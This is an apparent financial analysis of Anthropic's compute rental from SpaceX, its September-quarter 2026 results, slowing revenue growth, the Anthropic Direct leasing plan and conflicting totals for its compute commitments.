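Anthropic expected to have all the capacity in December, when it would be paying SpaceX about $37 billion a year. In June, SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google together were worth about $26 billion a year, according to a Reuters estimate cited by Verdict.

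The new price would cover about 800,000 GPUs if the added ones cost the same per GPU as the first 325,000, or about 550,000 if they cost as much as the GPUs SpaceX rents to Google.

The $120.5 billion is a maximum, as the original $45 billion was. If either side gives notice as early as possible, one agreement ends in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. From December until the agreements end, Anthropic would owe $12–19 billion, or 10–15% of the maximum, depending on how the monthly price is divided between the two.

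*'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. In June, SpaceX had told the US securities regulator that its business did not substantially depend on the Anthropic agreements. It could still find other customers if chips stay scarce, but one that pays $3.1 billion a month would be much harder to replace than one that pays $1.25 billion.

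The expansion is also strong evidence that Anthropic was still short of computing. The company already had all of Colossus 1 and contracts for many gigawatts elsewhere, so it had little reason to rent more than twice as much from SpaceX, at a high price, unless it needed the computing before that other capacity was available. But it may have wanted some of it for research, so the expansion doesn't prove that Anthropic still had too little to serve its customers.

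### The third quarter

Anthropic's amended S-1 of 2 November showed that revenue grew 47% in the September quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before, and that its operating profit had turned into a loss.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
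| Operating result | +$974 million | –$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin fell to 15%, but revenue grew, so adjusted profit rose slightly, from $2.2 billion to about $2.5 billion. The filed figures were a little better than the preliminary ones Bloomberg reported in October, which Mowshowitz gives as $16.8 billion of revenue and an 11% margin.

According to Rijo, Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. It said the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year commitments, and that this compute was also the main reason for the lower adjusted margin.

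Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that the $5.0 billion is almost exactly what SpaceX received from Customer B. Neither company has linked the two figures, but SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of Anthropic's short-term compute.

Anthropic has not said how much extra it paid. The table shows what the operating result would have been if it had bought the same compute at multi-year prices:

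| Assumed extra cost of short-term compute | The same compute at multi-year prices | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | $4.4 billion | about zero |
| 50% | $3.3 billion | +$1.1 billion |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | +$1.9 billion |

Any premium above 13% is enough to explain the whole loss, and "significantly more" suggests the premium was higher than that. But the donation charges are also large enough to explain the loss on their own. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion even at the prices it paid.

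Anthropic's realistic alternative to renting the capacity was to have less computing, not the same amount at a lower price, so a loss also doesn't show that renting was a mistake. Anthropic paid SpaceX about $3.5 billion more than in the previous quarter and took in $5.4 billion more from customers. Some of that revenue would have come anyway, and some of the chips may have gone to research, so the accounts don't show whether the deal paid for itself within the quarter.

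### Why did growth slow?

Growth of 47% a quarter equals about 4.6-fold growth a year. That is far slower than in the spring, and less than half the tenfold growth at the top of Anthropic's plan. Still, the $5.4 billion Anthropic added in three months was more than its revenue for all of 2025.

A continuing shortage is one possible explanation, but probably not the main one. Although Anthropic warned of tight capacity in the middle of the quarter, its compute spending rose by 77%, much faster than its revenue. Even if short-term compute cost twice as much as other compute, Anthropic's capacity would still have grown by more than 50%. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and it would probably have held up better if a lack of chips had been the main limit on sales.

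The cut in weekly limits explains very little, because it took effect only two weeks before the quarter ended and did not apply to the pay-by-use businesses that bring in most of the revenue.

Price cuts slowed growth slightly. Without the roughly $600 million of reductions and discounts, growth would have been about 52%, assuming customers had used Claude just as much. Lower prices may have increased usage, in which case the effect was even smaller.

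Stronger rivals are a better explanation. Mowshowitz writes that many users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable's rules on keeping customers' data caused problems, and that OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up in the last quarter. The discounts support his account, since a company that can't meet demand has little reason to lower its prices, but they could also reflect falling costs.

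The most worrying possibility for Anthropic is that demand is weakening. Williams suggests that the market for Claude Code and other products may be nearly saturated. The evidence is mixed. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, but a yearly comparison may not show a recent slowdown. Sacra estimates that run-rate revenue grew from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, an increase of only 23%.

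The slowdown probably came mostly from competition and the end of an exceptional surge, and less from the shortage and lower prices. One quarter is not enough to tell whether the slowdown is temporary.

### Replacing short-term compute with Anthropic Direct

Anthropic plans to replace its expensive short-term compute with long-term capacity in data centers it doesn't share. It calls this plan Anthropic Direct. Partner companies find the land and power, provide the buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, according to Forlini. Rent under the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion, excluding interest.

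Under the plan, Anthropic reserves space and power early, because they take longest to arrange, but waits to order chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to a passage of the filing that Cape Fear Advisors quotes. A company renting a finished data center has to commit to space, power and chips together. Ordering chips later reduces the risk of overbuying that Amodei described in February, because if growth slows, Anthropic may have to pay for empty buildings but not for chips it can't use.

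Anthropic also needs help paying for the equipment. Banks have arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and network equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with the first deliveries due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026).

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its chip rent with notes to Broadcom. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.54 billion in five years. Long-term compute is cheaper per chip, but interest on the postponed payments offsets some of the saving.

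Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops once the new sites open. But SpaceX's capacity could end before the replacements are ready, since SpaceX can give notice from January 2027 and all of its capacity could be gone by the end of May. Some of the replacements also depend on other companies getting money, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its data center. If such projects are late, Anthropic will have to keep paying SpaceX's prices, provided SpaceX still wants to rent to it.

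### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

Within about a week, reported totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $542 billion to $895.4 billion. Most of the gap seems to come from what each total includes.

| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Draft prospectus | $518 billion | Compute that Anthropic largely could not cancel |
| Forlini, 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, and $125–150 billion starting in 2028–2031 |
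| Mowshowitz, 28 October | roughly $800 billion | His reading of the same filing |
| Amended S-1, 2 November | about $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |

Anthropic did not sign more than $300 billion of new contracts between 26 October and 2 November. According to Rijo, the first filing left the total blank, so anyone who wanted one had to add up the parts. Mowshowitz may have included the $125.2 billion of leases and the $120.5 billion for SpaceX in his total. Adding both to Forlini's range gives $788–813 billion. Some commitments grew that week, but by much less. The commitment to Google, for example, rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

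The $895.4 billion is the most complete figure, but Anthropic may never pay all of it. About $213.8 billion is for arrangements that are conditional or can be terminated. Without those, the total is about $682 billion.

The $895.4 billion total probably includes only a small part of the SpaceX agreements. Of the $69.8 billion due in the year after 30 September, Cape Fear Advisors assigns about $45.8 billion to longer-term suppliers and $4.3 billion to conditional or terminable arrangements. That leaves $19.7 billion, roughly what Anthropic would owe SpaceX up to the earliest dates it could exit the agreements. If that remainder is for SpaceX, keeping the SpaceX capacity until 2029 would add about $100 billion to the total.

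Whether Anthropic can afford its commitments depends on how fast it grows. Cape Fear Advisors calculates revenue for the four quarters after September on two assumptions, which can be compared with the $69.8 billion due over the same period:

| Growth after September 2026 | Revenue over four quarters | Commitments due per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 47% a quarter | $193.6 billion | 36 cents |
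| Keeps falling as steeply as it did in the third quarter | $81.7 billion | 85 cents |

On the slower path, Anthropic would have very little left for salaries and everything else. It could survive one such year, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, but several would be much more dangerous. Anthropic expects almost half of the $895.4 billion to fall due before the end of 2030, according to a Reuters report cited in AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). That averages about $100 billion a year, while revenue in the September quarter was running at $68 billion a year.
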